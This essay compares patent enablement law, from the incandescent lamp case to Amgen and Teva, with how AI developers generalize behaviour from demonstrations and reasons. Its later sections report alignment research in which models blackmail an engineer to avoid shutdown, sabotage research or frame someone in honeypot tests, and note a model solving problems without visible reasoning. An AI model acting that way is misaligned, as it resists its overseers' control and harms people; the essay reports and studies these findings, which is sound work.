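Conservative substitution is like starting with a combination that works and moving one tumbler. Each combination has 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbors that differ from it in one position, so the 26 combinations have at most 49,400 neighbors. Someone could test all of these, and many might work. But the inventor has also claimed combinations that differ from all 26 in nearly every position, and testing the neighbors would help little in finding those.

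Gorsuch conceded that the analogy may oversimplify a bit. For example, it leaves out how often a random setting works. If one setting in ten opened the lock, most people could open it within a few minutes. It would then seem odd to say the inventor had not taught them to open it, even though more than 10¹²⁹ working combinations would still be unlisted. Much of the dispute about the rule is over whether enabling a class means enabling people to get *some* working member of it, or to get any member they choose without a search.

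### Objections to the rule

Amgen argued that the Federal Circuit, which had ruled against it, had confused whether a skilled person can make the antibodies with how long it would take to make them all. In its question to the Supreme Court, which appears in AIPLA's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds Federal Circuit’s Decision in Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen said the lower court required people to identify and make "all or nearly all" of the class without substantial time and effort. Almost any large class would fail that test. Gorsuch agreed that total effort is the wrong measure, but he did not think the Federal Circuit had used it. The problem was that Amgen had offered little more than advice to use trial and error, even to a scientist who wanted only one new antibody.

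Amgen also complained that the Federal Circuit had set a higher standard for functional genus claims than for others. The Supreme Court replied that one standard applies to all patents, and that a broader claim requires more to meet it. Finally, Amgen warned that a ruling against it could destroy the incentive to make breakthrough inventions. The Court left this concern to Congress and did not say whether Amgen's prediction was right.

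Karshtedt, Lemley and Seymore had defended a similar prediction at length in *The Death of the Genus Claim* (2021). They argued that courts used to uphold claims to classes of chemicals as long as a chemist could make and use the members, but that over about thirty years the Federal Circuit had begun to require that the patent teach a chemist exactly which members would work. A large class nearly always includes many untested members, so claims to such classes hardly ever survive a court challenge. An inventor who can protect only a few specific molecules may then lose the market to a rival who slightly changes one of them. Lemley (2023) supported Amgen before the Supreme Court in *Brief of Intellectual Property Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, filed on behalf of 14 professors by the count in IPWatchdog's *Amici Filings in Amgen Encourage the Supreme Court* (2023).

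The best reply to this argument is probably in *Holland Furniture*, where the Court said that a claim to every starch that works would discourage people from looking for better ones. Sanofi's antibody had a different sequence from Amgen's drug, but a valid claim to the whole class would have let Amgen keep it off the market. Broad claims may therefore encourage the first inventor and discourage the second. The statute's wording does not show which effect is larger, and the Court did not try to determine this.

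Jeffrey Lefstin's *The Formal Structure of Patent Law and the Limits of Enablement* (2008) raised a more basic difficulty, which is that almost every patent claim covers infinitely many possible things. A claim to a chair with four legs covers chairs of every height and color, including chairs made from materials not yet invented. If "full scope" meant everything a claim covers, no inventor could enable a claim, so the phrase has to mean something less.

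The Supreme Court accepts that a patent need not describe how to make every member of a class, but it has not given a general test for which differences between members the disclosure must cover. The older cases suggest that it must cover differences that affect whether the invention works, such as the choice of starch in the glue, but need not cover others, such as the shape of Neilson's container.

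### Britain and the European Patent Office

The UK Supreme Court developed a similar idea into a rule in *Regeneron v. Kymab* (2020). The case was about mice that produce antibodies for human medicine. Researchers had already put human antibody genes into mice, but this tended to weaken the animals' immune systems. Regeneron's idea was to combine human genes for the variable part of the antibody, which attaches to the target, with mouse genes for the rest. The mice then stayed healthy and still produced the human part that drug developers needed.

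Regeneron's claims covered such mice no matter how much of the human variable region they contained. But when Regeneron filed its application in 2001, a skilled person following the patent could have inserted only a small part of that region. Scientists needed about ten more years to insert all of it.

The Court of Appeal had upheld the patents because Regeneron's idea would benefit every type of mouse in the class once someone managed to make it. The Supreme Court disagreed by four to one. Lord Briggs held that the disclosure must enable a skilled person to make substantially all the types of product that the claim covers. Inventors may rely on a general principle without testing every type, but they do so at their own risk. The requirement applies only across what Briggs called a "relevant range", meaning the range of a variable that significantly affects how useful the product is for its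 purpose. Regeneron therefore did not have to show that its method worked for mice with tails of every length, but the amount of human genetic material mattered because mice with more of it can produce a greater variety of human antibodies.

This is a fairly good answer to Lefstin, because it gives a reason to ignore most of the endless differences between members. It can still be very strict. Regeneron made a real advance and disclosed how to make some useful mice, but it lost because a skilled person could not yet make the most valuable ones.

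The European Patent Office (EPO) has generally been more permissive, although European and UK law word the requirement very similarly. In *Genentech I* (1988), an EPO appeal board held that disclosing one way of carrying out an invention can be enough, even if some variants are unavailable or unsuitable, as long as the skilled person knows of others that would have the same effect. A challenger on this ground usually has to raise serious doubts and support them with verifiable facts. However, the boards have sometimes required more than one example, including enough information to carry out the invention across the whole claimed range.

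The two approaches led to different results for Regeneron. In 2015 an EPO appeal board upheld one of its two patents in amended form, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held both invalid. The EPO also allows a claim to cover some members that don't work if the patent tells the reader how to find the working ones with reasonable effort, so a screening method like Amgen's roadmap would probably have a better chance there than in the United States.

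### US decisions since 2023

US courts have applied *Amgen* strictly. Four months after that decision, in *Baxalta Incorporated v. Genentech, Inc.* (2023), the Federal Circuit considered claims to antibodies for treating hemophilia. The claims covered antibodies that bind to the blood-clotting protein factor IX or its active form and increase the active form's clotting activity. Baxalta had disclosed the sequences of 11 such antibodies and a method of generating and screening more.

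Only 1.6% of the thousands of antibodies the inventors had screened with this method had the claimed effect. At that rate, a scientist would have to screen about 60 to find one. The court saw no material difference from *Amgen* and held the claims invalid. Amgen's supporters might reasonably say that people can use this method, since its odds are far better than those of a lock that opens once in a million attempts.

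Knobbe Martens' *Well-Known Genus, Novel Method* lists three more cases, from 2025 and 2026, in which patents with broad functional claims failed. One of them, *Brita v. ITC* (2025), concerned household water filters rather than drugs. Brita had claimed filters that achieved a certain level of performance, whatever they were made of, but its disclosure enabled only filters made from a block of carbon.

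In another case, *OssiFi-Mab v. Amgen* (2026), OssiFi-Mab accused Amgen of infringement and sought royalties on Evenity, Amgen's antibody drug for osteoporosis, which had US sales of $1.1 billion in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amgen’s Own High Court Loss Cited in Pushback to Evenity Claims* (2026), Amgen relied on case law that grew out of its own Supreme Court defeat. Amgen won in February 2026, but the decision came from a federal trial court in Massachusetts, so other courts do not have to follow it.

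The Federal Circuit's July 2026 decision in *Wyeth v. AstraZeneca* binds trial courts. Cooley's *Enablement Risks for Method of Treatment Claims After Wyeth v. AstraZeneca* (2026) reports that the decision left Wyeth without the $107.5 million a jury had awarded it. Wyeth had claimed a method of treating certain lung cancers with a daily dose of a drug that permanently disables a protein called EGFR. Helm and Murray's *Fed. Circ. In July* (2026) explains that the patents disclosed three example compounds and showed that they worked in laboratory experiments, but gave no results from patients. The patents suggested broad dose ranges, which for at least two of the three compounds included doses higher than patients could tolerate.

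Part of what Wyeth had claimed was a daily dose that would be both effective and safe. Its examples showed that the compounds could disable the protein, but not how to choose such a dose. Wyeth emphasized in the patents that the right dose was hard to predict and depended on the individual patient. Helm and Murray point out that drug companies often stress this sort of unpredictability to show that their inventions were not obvious. The companies then have difficulty arguing that a skilled person could easily work out the missing details.

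The same court was more generous to the patent holder in April 2026. It upheld Teva's claims to treating headache with an already well-known class of antibodies, according to Goodwin's *Federal Circuit Reverses JMOL and Reinstates Jury Verdict in Teva v. Lilly* (2026).

### The same rule for demonstrations

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit unfinished work on every kind of request, but all the demonstrations are about updating files. Under the full-scope rule, these demonstrations would have to lead the assistant to behave as intended across all the differences that matter to the goal, such as the type of task and the reason it went unfinished. The developer wouldn't have to demonstrate every possible file name, because file names hardly matter. The rule would also allow some further testing, for example to adjust how much detail the assistant gives. But if the developer had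 to test each kind of request and add demonstrations wherever the assistant failed, the original set would be more like a research assignment. One argument for the patent rule doesn't apply here, because a developer who states a broad goal doesn't prevent anyone else from pursuing it. A stricter rule might still be justified for demonstrations than for patents, because a scientist who screens 60 antibodies can discard the 59 that fail, whereas an assistant's failures reach its users unless someone catches them first.

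## Examples that come with a common quality or a reason

The common quality that the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *Amgen* could support a claim to a whole class because it would let other people identify further members without a long search. The patent's owner lost the 1895 light-bulb case because the claimed materials shared no such quality. Developers hope for a similar benefit when they explain to an AI system why a demonstrated reply is right.

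### Paper, bamboo and six thousand plants

An incandescent lamp gives light when an electric current heats a thin conductor until it glows. Inventors had tried for many years to make one cheap enough for homes, but carbon conductors fell apart so quickly that electricians came to think carbon was unsuitable. William Sawyer and Albon Man made their conductors from charred paper and wood, and they applied for a patent in January 1880. The patent office granted the patent in 1885, with one claim to conductors of carbonized paper and several broader claims to conductors of any carbonized "fibrous or textile material".

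Sawyer and Man's lamp was never a commercial success. Thomas Edison's was, and it used a loop of carbonized bamboo about six inches long and five thousandths of an inch thick. Bamboo is fibrous, so the company that then held Sawyer and Man's patent sued a company that used Edison's lamps. (By that time the company suing was itself selling substantially the same lamp as Edison.)

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broad claims in *The Incandescent Lamp Patent* (1895). It left the claim to carbonized paper alone because everyone agreed that Edison had not infringed it. Justice Henry Brown's opinion relied heavily on how long Edison had needed to find a material that worked. Edison and his assistants had examined more than 6,000 plants. They tried 30 or 40 kinds of wood and gave them up as hopeless. After a strip of bamboo on the edge of a palm-leaf fan gave surprisingly good results, Edison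 sent a man to Japan and China, who sent back about 40 kinds of bamboo for testing. Only about three species of bamboo, one Amazonian cane and one or two agave fibers worked. That is roughly one plant in a thousand, compared with 1.6% of the antibodies in *Baxalta*.

Brown also explained why bamboo worked. In the part Edison used, the fibers run nearly parallel and the cells are small, so a thin strip turns into even carbon. In wood, other fibers cross the long ones, and the cells are so large that the carbon comes out porous and crumbly. Brown called the fibers "rather a disadvantage" and wrote that lamps would last at least six times as long if bamboo kept its cell structure but had no fibers. Sawyer and Man had therefore defined their class by its fibers, which were not the reason any of its members worked.

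Brown suggested that the broad claim might have been acceptable if Sawyer and Man had discovered a quality, common to fibrous and textile materials generally, that suited them to the lamp. He imagined an article that people had always made from minerals or porcelain until an inventor made it from wood. The inventor might be able to claim all woods if woods in general were suitable, but if only one wood had the right qualities, other people would be free to find and use a different wood that was as good or better.

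Sawyer and Man had given reasons in their patent for preferring plant materials to mineral carbon: the materials were easy to cut to shape, and the carbon made from them was pure, even and tough. Brown did not discuss these reasons, but Edison's crumbly wood carbon suggests that much of the list was untrue of most plant materials. Merely asserting that a class has a common advantage does not give other people a way to find the members that work.

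### A family of chemicals with a common structure

The Court applied the same idea to rubber in *Corona Cord Tire Company v. Dovan Chemical Corporation* (1928). Manufacturers vulcanize rubber by heating it with sulfur. The heat damages the rubber, so they add a chemical called an accelerator to shorten the process. Morris Weiss had patented the use of diphenylguanidine, or DPG, as an accelerator. Three of his claims covered every "disubstituted guanidine", meaning every compound made by replacing two of guanidine's hydrogen atoms with other groups of atoms.

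Weiss lost the claims to DPG because another chemist, George Kratz, had shown in 1916 that it worked. He lost the three broad claims partly because an article had already reported the use of disubstituted guanidines, and partly because he had not shown a common quality that made the whole class effective. The class had between 50 and 100 members, and quite a number were not accelerators.

Unlike Sawyer and Man's plants, these compounds shared a definite chemical structure, and a chemist could tell from a compound's formula whether it belonged to the class. But Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that nobody could forecast an accelerator's action from its chemical composition. Kratz, for example, needed the same small amount of DPG, which has two phenyl groups, as of the related compound with one, but about seven times as much of the compound with three. Even knowing all three results,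 a chemist would have had little idea what a different pair of groups would do.

### What makes a common quality useful

The Court did not set out a test for such a quality, but its decisions suggest three conditions. The members of the class must share the quality, it must be what makes them work, and people must be able to check for it before trying a member out. The table applies these conditions to the two classes above, to the starch glue in *Holland Furniture*, and to a narrower class of plants that nobody claimed.

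| Class | Defining feature | Can people check for it before a trial? | Do all members share it? | Does it make them work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrous and textile materials | Fibers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disubstituted guanidines | Two replaced hydrogen atoms | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Starch glues as good as animal glue | How well the finished glue performs | No | Yes | No, it is the result |
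| Plants with a cell structure like bamboo's | Small cells and nearly parallel fibers | Yes, with a microscope | Yes | Yes, on Brown's account |

The causal condition matters because an inventor has usually tested only a few members of a class. Suppose the first five plants that made good lamps all grew in Asia. Anyone can check where a plant grows, but this shared feature would give little reason to expect a sixth Asian plant to work. Small cells would give a much better reason, because they affect how the carbon forms. Similarly, every green emerald in Goodman's sample had been examined before time t, but examining an emerald doesn't make it green.

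This condition may be too strict. Taft noted that nobody fully understood how accelerators worked, and manufacturers used them anyway. If chemists had tested 45 of 50 disubstituted guanidines and all 45 had worked, they could reasonably have expected the other five to work without knowing why. Brown's example of the woods also seems to require only that woods generally be suitable. Knowing the cause is most useful when the class is large and the inventor has tested very little of it, which was true of Sawyer and Man and is usually true of a developer.

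A related idea in philosophy is the natural kind, a class whose members behave alike because of something in their makeup. Gold is a standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the rest. Jade is not a natural kind, because the name covers two different minerals that look alike, and test results from one may not apply to the other.

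Chin (2012), in *The Ontological Function of the Patent Document*, similarly treats a patent claim as a request that the patent system accept that a certain kind of useful thing exists. A kind is a category of objects or processes that can produce a beneficial effect. On this view, the written description requirement determines when the system makes that commitment, and the enablement requirement determines whether the commitment is justified. This helps explain why courts look beyond the examples, since an inventor who claims a class is asserting something about members that nobody has made.

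However, the members of a class defined only by its function may share a beneficial effect and nothing else. Spring traps, glue boards and cats all catch mice, but taking a spring trap apart teaches nothing about glue. A few examples support a claim to the whole class only if its members produce the effect for the same reason. Amgen's antibodies may well have met that condition, because they all attach to the same small region of PCSK9. But they failed the condition that people be able to check before a trial, because scientists could not reliably tell from an antibody's sequence whether it would attach there and block PCSK9.

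### Giving the reason with a demonstration

Suppose a demonstration shows an assistant that has updated fourteen of fifteen files and names the one it missed. The developer could add to the reply the reason that the user will decide what to do next based on this report and would otherwise believe something false. An assistant can usually judge before it replies whether its report would mislead the user. The same reason applies when the assistant hasn't booked a hotel or has written a letter that is too long, and it is why the developer wants the disclosure. "The request was about files" is like the fibers in the lamp, because it is true of every demonstration but has nothing to do with why the reply is right.

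In the earlier example of the warning rule, suppose the developer's reason implies that only three of the ten features matter. Those three have 2³ = 8 combinations, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and eight examples, one for each combination, determine the answer in all 1,024 situations. In general, if only k features matter, 2ᵏ well-chosen examples are enough. This assumes that the learner understands the reason and uses it to rule out the other features, and developers have to test by experiment whether it does.

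### The experiments in Teaching Claude Why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the most relevant experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier Anthropic research had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The new experiments used three tests of this kind, called honeypots, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

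Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on cases like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Each transcript showed the right action in a very similar situation, yet training on them reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new replies to such dilemmas with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training the model on the replies. The new replies also avoided the unethical option but more often discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

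In their most efficient data, the user instead faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control of the riskiest steps. Unlike in the tests, the assistant never has to resist temptation itself.

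| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Average misaligned rate on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, selected for good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with more ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
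| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result from test-like data while using about 1/28 as many tokens. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger test-like set. The broader assessment is stronger evidence than the 1% score on the three tests, because a developer could get a low score on those by teaching a model to recognize them.

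Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example of this. Its training included dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching principles without chat demonstrations. They had Claude write documents about Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have. The documents took the form of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and Claude also wrote fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The researchers trained a model on this material before its ordinary chat training. A large set that emphasized the stories reduced the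 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI character was thinking and why it acted as it did. In further experiments on smaller models, the documents' benefit persisted through reinforcement learning.

These results fit the idea that reasons help, but the experiments did not isolate reasons from other qualities that make a reply good. The replies in the weaker set of dilemmas also contained some ethical reasoning. In one, the assistant refused to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks. The two sets therefore differ in how much reasoning the replies contain, or perhaps in how good that reasoning is.

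The advice data raises the same difficulty. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misaligned rate was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the explanations, the advice itself, or both. A cleaner experiment would delete the reasons from the best replies, leave the decisions unchanged, and train a second model on the result.

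### Real explanations and scrambled ones

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, made a comparison closer to that, though on a simpler task. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how natural, comprehensive and relevant the responses were. One version learned from 10,000 conversations with scores alone, and another learned from the same conversations with scores and explanations. Larger models wrote both the scores and the explanations. The version trained with explanations did better in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

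The advantage mostly carried over to other kinds of conversation. For naturalness, the researchers used each of six training sets to train one model with explanations and one without, then tested every model on seven sets of conversations. The model with explanations had the lower error in 38 of the 42 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. All three exceptions involved models trained on chats with AI assistants and then tested on rating film dialogue or answers to questions about products.

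Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with nonsense. In one version, they drew words at random from all the explanations, so the words could not explain any particular score. In another, they used random words from a dictionary. Averaged over the seven test sets, real explanations reduced the squared error on naturalness by about 31% compared with scores alone. Random words from the explanations reduced it by about 14%, and dictionary words by about 6%.

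So almost half of the benefit appeared even when the explanations explained nothing. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Noise could also account for some of the improvement in *Teaching Claude Why*, although it would not easily explain why 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The rest of the benefit in Shah and colleagues' experiment depended on the content of the explanations. They cite a 2023 study by Ludan and colleagues in which training with explanations also made models less likely to rely on misleading correlations. That result is consistent with the idea that a reason helps a learner reject rival goals that happen to fit the examples.

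### Does alignment training generalize?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This claim covers alignment training as a whole, so it does not show that reasons fail to help. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic's training still often had narrow effects in December 2026, then reasons, documents and stories had not solved the problem.

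There is also evidence that training can generalize without any special emphasis on reasons. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and tried to improve several benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general abilities. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study did not compare examples with and without reasons, but it suggests that the weak result from Kutasov and colleagues' first set of dilemmas may be due as much to that particular set as to the limits of demonstrations in general.

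Giving good reasons with a set of examples probably helps a model generalize better from them, but nobody can yet predict how much it will help for a new goal. A developer who adds reasons still has to test the model on situations unlike the training data.

### A reason is also finite text

One might object that a reason cannot solve the problem of finite examples because it is also a finite text, open to many readings. Suppose the developer explains that the assistant should name the missing file "so that the user can fix it". A model could conclude that it need not mention a missed deadline, since nobody can fix that. If the developer instead writes "so that the user is not misled", someone has to decide whether leaving out a detail that most people would not care about misleads the user. The developer can explain what "misled" means, but the words of that explanation also need interpreting.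 Kripke's skeptic would raise the same objection to any rule for applying a rule.

A reason does leave some ambiguity, as the objection says, but what remains may be much easier to deal with. Fifteen files and a reply are consistent with an enormous number of rules, many of which no person would think of. The word "misled" has some disputed cases, but the human writing a model is trained on includes many uses of the word, so the model will probably classify most cases as the developer would. In the warning example, the developer's words reduced 2¹⁰²⁴ rules to 256. If the model misinterpreted one of the three features, its rule would be wrong in some situations but could still be right in many others.

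Longer explanations have the same limit. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of daily conversations, and it relies on Claude to use good judgment in context.

### Reciting a reason without acting on it

A model may also learn to give the right reason without acting on it. In a typical blackmail transcript from Kutasov and colleagues, a model noted that using an employee's affair as leverage could count as blackmail. It gave that concern too little weight and went ahead, because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal of serving American interests.

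Kutasov and colleagues recognized that a model trained on documents about the constitution might memorize them without behaving any better. They found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test, which they took as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behavior separately. Later reinforcement learning also improved recall without improving the open-ended answers. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself.

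Asking a model for its reasons is therefore a weak test, and it may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a reader may not see what led to a decision.

A developer can learn more from cases where the reason and the surface pattern of the examples call for different behavior. Suppose a user says, "I know the last file is locked, so skip it and don't mention it again." An assistant that had only learned to list unfinished files would probably list it anyway, while one that acted on the reason would see that leaving it out misleads nobody. Or suppose the assistant updates all fifteen files and notices that the changes have broken a sixteenth, which the user never mentioned. No requested file is unfinished, so an assistant following the surface pattern would have nothing to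 report, but a user who reads only "all fifteen files updated" will probably assume the rest of the project still works.

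## When one example is enough because the reader knows the class

A reason helps a learner work out what a set of examples has in common, but a learner that already knows the class may need neither the reason nor many examples. This is roughly why the Federal Circuit upheld Teva's headache patents in April 2026, even though Teva had claimed the use of a whole class of antibodies and disclosed only one that was strictly a member of it.

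### One antibody and a treatment for headache

CGRP is a human protein that increases blood flow when it binds to certain cells, which can accompany headache. Some antibodies attach to CGRP and block it. By November 2006, the date that matters for Teva's patents, scientists had mouse versions of these antibodies, and a product catalog offered one called 4901 for sale. The human immune system would reject a mouse antibody, so scientists "humanize" it, converting it into a form the body accepts.

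Teva patented a method of treating headache, or making it less frequent, by giving a person an effective amount of any humanized antibody that blocks CGRP. It disclosed one such antibody, G1, the active ingredient in its drug Ajovy, along with several mouse antibodies and some existing methods of humanizing them. Eli Lilly sells a competing drug, Emgality, whose antibody has a different sequence. Teva sued, and a jury awarded it $176.5 million in 2022, as Goodwin reports. The trial judge overturned the verdict, ruling that Teva had disclosed too little. The Federal Circuit reinstated it in *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Prost.

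Besides the headache patents, Teva once had patents on the antibodies themselves. Lilly challenged claims in those patents and persuaded the patent office that they were obvious, arguing that antibodies that block CGRP "were well known in the art" and that humanizing them was routine. Those statements later helped Teva defend the headache patents, because an inventor need not teach what skilled people already know.

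Prost relied on three findings that a reasonable jury could have made:

- Scientists already knew about antibodies that block CGRP and knew how to make them.
- Humanizing a mouse antibody was routine.
- A skilled person who read the patent would have understood that all humanized antibodies that block CGRP treat headache.

The finding that the antibodies all treat headache mattered most, because it made the differences between them unimportant. For example, an antibody can attach to any of three regions of CGRP, and Lilly pointed out that all of Teva's examples attach to the same one. Prost replied that antibodies attaching to the other regions would still treat headache.

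The court also distinguished the case from *Amgen*, where scientists had to test each candidate to learn whether it was in the class. Prost assumed, for the sake of argument, that making every antibody that blocks CGRP would have taken an unreasonable amount of work, but the claims still survived. In Prost's view, the research that mattered was finding out which of these antibodies treat headache, which Teva had already done, and making the rest would be "more akin to extra credit".

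Lilly also objected that the mouse antibodies shouldn't count as examples, since the claims covered only humanized ones. Prost answered that humanizing each one took a single routine step, which Teva had disclosed. Lilly later raised this issue in one of its two questions to the full court, both listed on Fed Circuit Blog's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Co* page.

### Does knowing some members help with the rest?

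Hughes (2026), in *Be careful what you wish for*, criticizes the decision on scientific grounds. If a class has millions of possible members, a few hundred known ones are "a drop in the ocean", and they do not speed up making the others. Hughes adds that finding an antibody that treats a disease is much harder than finding one that only binds to the right target.

I think this objection is right about a scientist who wants a particular antibody that nobody has made. It is weaker when any antibody will do, as for a patient, who needs only one. But the same was true in *Amgen*, where anyone could have used one of the 26. The real difference is that Amgen claimed its antibodies for every purpose, while Teva claimed only the use of antibodies to treat headache. Even that may matter little commercially because, as Hughes notes, a method claim can cover a drug's main or only use and so keep out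 competitors almost as well as a claim to the drug itself.

European practice shows how the finding about headache could have been the opposite. The EPO asks whether a treatment is credible across everything the claim covers. Hughes describes a case about treating itch in cats, in which the patent owner's own later data showed that an antibody covered by the claim did not have the claimed effect.

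The scope of *Teva* is still in dispute. Lilly told the full Federal Circuit that the ruling "opens a truck-sized hole in enablement and written description law", according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win*. Orange Book Blog's *Revisiting Teva v. Lilly* (2026) defends a narrower reading. A jury had sided with Teva, Lilly had to prove the patents invalid by clear and convincing evidence, and Lilly's own words established that the class was well known. Amgen and Sanofi, former opponents, filed a joint brief asking the court to limit the decision to those circumstances. Law360's *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid* reports that the full court declined to rehear the case, though one judge wrote that the holding "creates confusion".

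The narrower reading seems better to me, because otherwise an inventor could rescue almost any claim like Amgen's by adding "for treating high cholesterol".

### Older cases with the same pattern

*Teva* draws on a line of decisions about inventors who put a familiar class to a new use. In *In re Herschler* (1979), Herschler had found that a chemical called DMSO carries other substances through the skin. He claimed its use with any "physiologically active steroidal agent", but the claim depended on a 1963 application that gave a working example with only one kind of steroid. The court rejected the patent office's view that one steroid could not support a claim to steroids in general. Steroids may differ a great deal as drugs, but the evidence suggested that they were quite similar in how DMSO carries them through the skin. The court added that a claim to *new* steroids would have raised a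 different question.

In *Ajinomoto v. ITC* (2019), which Prost also discusses, the inventors had discovered that certain bacteria make more amino acids when a gene called yddG is more active. One way to increase its activity is to attach a stronger promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how much a cell uses a gene. The patent gave four examples of strong promoters, cited an article with more, and claimed the use of any "more potent promoter". That was enough, because biologists could find others with common tools and the inventors' contribution was their discovery about the gene.

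A patent on an easily described class can still fail if readers can't tell which members work. *Idenix v. Gilead* (2019) concerned a method of treating hepatitis C with compounds called 2'-methyl-up nucleosides. The patent owner said the size of the class didn't matter because every member would work, an argument that later succeeded for Teva. But the evidence did not show that they all worked, so scientists would have had to screen many thousands of compounds to find the ones that did.

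The purpose can also be too broad. Xencor had changed part of an antibody so that it stays in the body longer and patients need fewer injections. It sought claims to treating a patient with antibodies that carry this change and bind to C5, an immune protein. It disclosed one antibody to C5, 5G1.1. Xencor said that such antibodies were well known, but the patent office did not believe its expert and refused the claims. In *In re Xencor, Inc* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal. The court also agreed that "treating a patient" meant treating all patients and all diseases, because the application did not limit the treatment to any disease.

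One of Xencor's claims covered only 5G1.1 and its equivalents, and it failed too. Foley & Lardner's *Pharmaceutical Method-of-Use Claims After Teva v. Eli Lilly and In re Xencor* explains that narrowing the antibody did not narrow the treatment. Foley & Lardner also point out that the court deferred to a jury in *Teva* and to the patent office in *Xencor*. Some of the difference between the results therefore comes from who decided the facts.

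### Doing X with "something that does X"

Lilly argued that claiming a *use* of the antibodies rather than the antibodies themselves was just a change of wording. It relied on *University of Rochester v. G.D. Searle* (2004). The university had claimed a method of selectively inhibiting PGHS-2, the product of a particular gene, by giving the patient a compound that does so, but it disclosed no such compound, and there was no evidence that anyone knew of one.

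Prost described this as claiming a method of doing X using "something that does X". The claims in *Ariad* had the same form, since they covered reducing NF-κB activity with any substance that reduces it. Teva's claims did not, because the antibodies are defined as blocking CGRP, and it could have turned out that blocking CGRP doesn't treat headache.

This matters because a class can easily be defined so that every member serves the purpose. Every compound that inhibits PGHS-2 is, by definition, suitable for inhibiting PGHS-2, but a chemist who learns this still doesn't know which compound to make.

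An instruction to an AI system can have the same fault. Suppose a developer writes, "Be helpful by doing whatever is helpful." Every action in this class serves the goal, but only because the goal defines the class. A language model is better off than the chemist, because it has trained on countless descriptions of people helping each other, and it would probably do something sensible. But all of the guidance would come from that training. The instruction wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to fix, mention, or ignore a bug that the user didn't ask about.

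Given the instruction "Help users check your work by listing every file and whether you updated it," an assistant can recognize a list of files without first deciding what is helpful. A developer can separately test whether the list helps users check the work, and sometimes it doesn't. If the job involved 4,000 files, most users would never find the one marked "not updated".

### Predictable and unpredictable fields

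How much one example can support also depends on the field. US courts call a field predictable if a skilled person can tell from known principles how an untested variation will behave. *In re Fisher* (1970) treated mechanical and electrical inventions as typically predictable, so that a single example can support a broad claim, and most chemical reactions and effects on the body as unpredictable. An engineer can calculate whether a longer lever will work, but a biologist who alters an antibody, as in *Amgen*, usually has to test the result.

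The courts don't always draw this line well. Burk and Lemley (2001), in *Is Patent Law Technology-Specific?*, compared software with biotechnology and found that the Federal Circuit applied the same statute very differently to each. In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint* (1990), an inventor had claimed an improved way of entering and storing data on a terminal. The court did not require the details of the program because it thought a programmer could easily write one, and it called turning a complete idea into code "a mere clerical function to a skilled programmer". In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), it held that an inventor can normally describe software just by stating its functions. Biotechnology patents had to meet strict disclosure requirements that patents in other fields did not.

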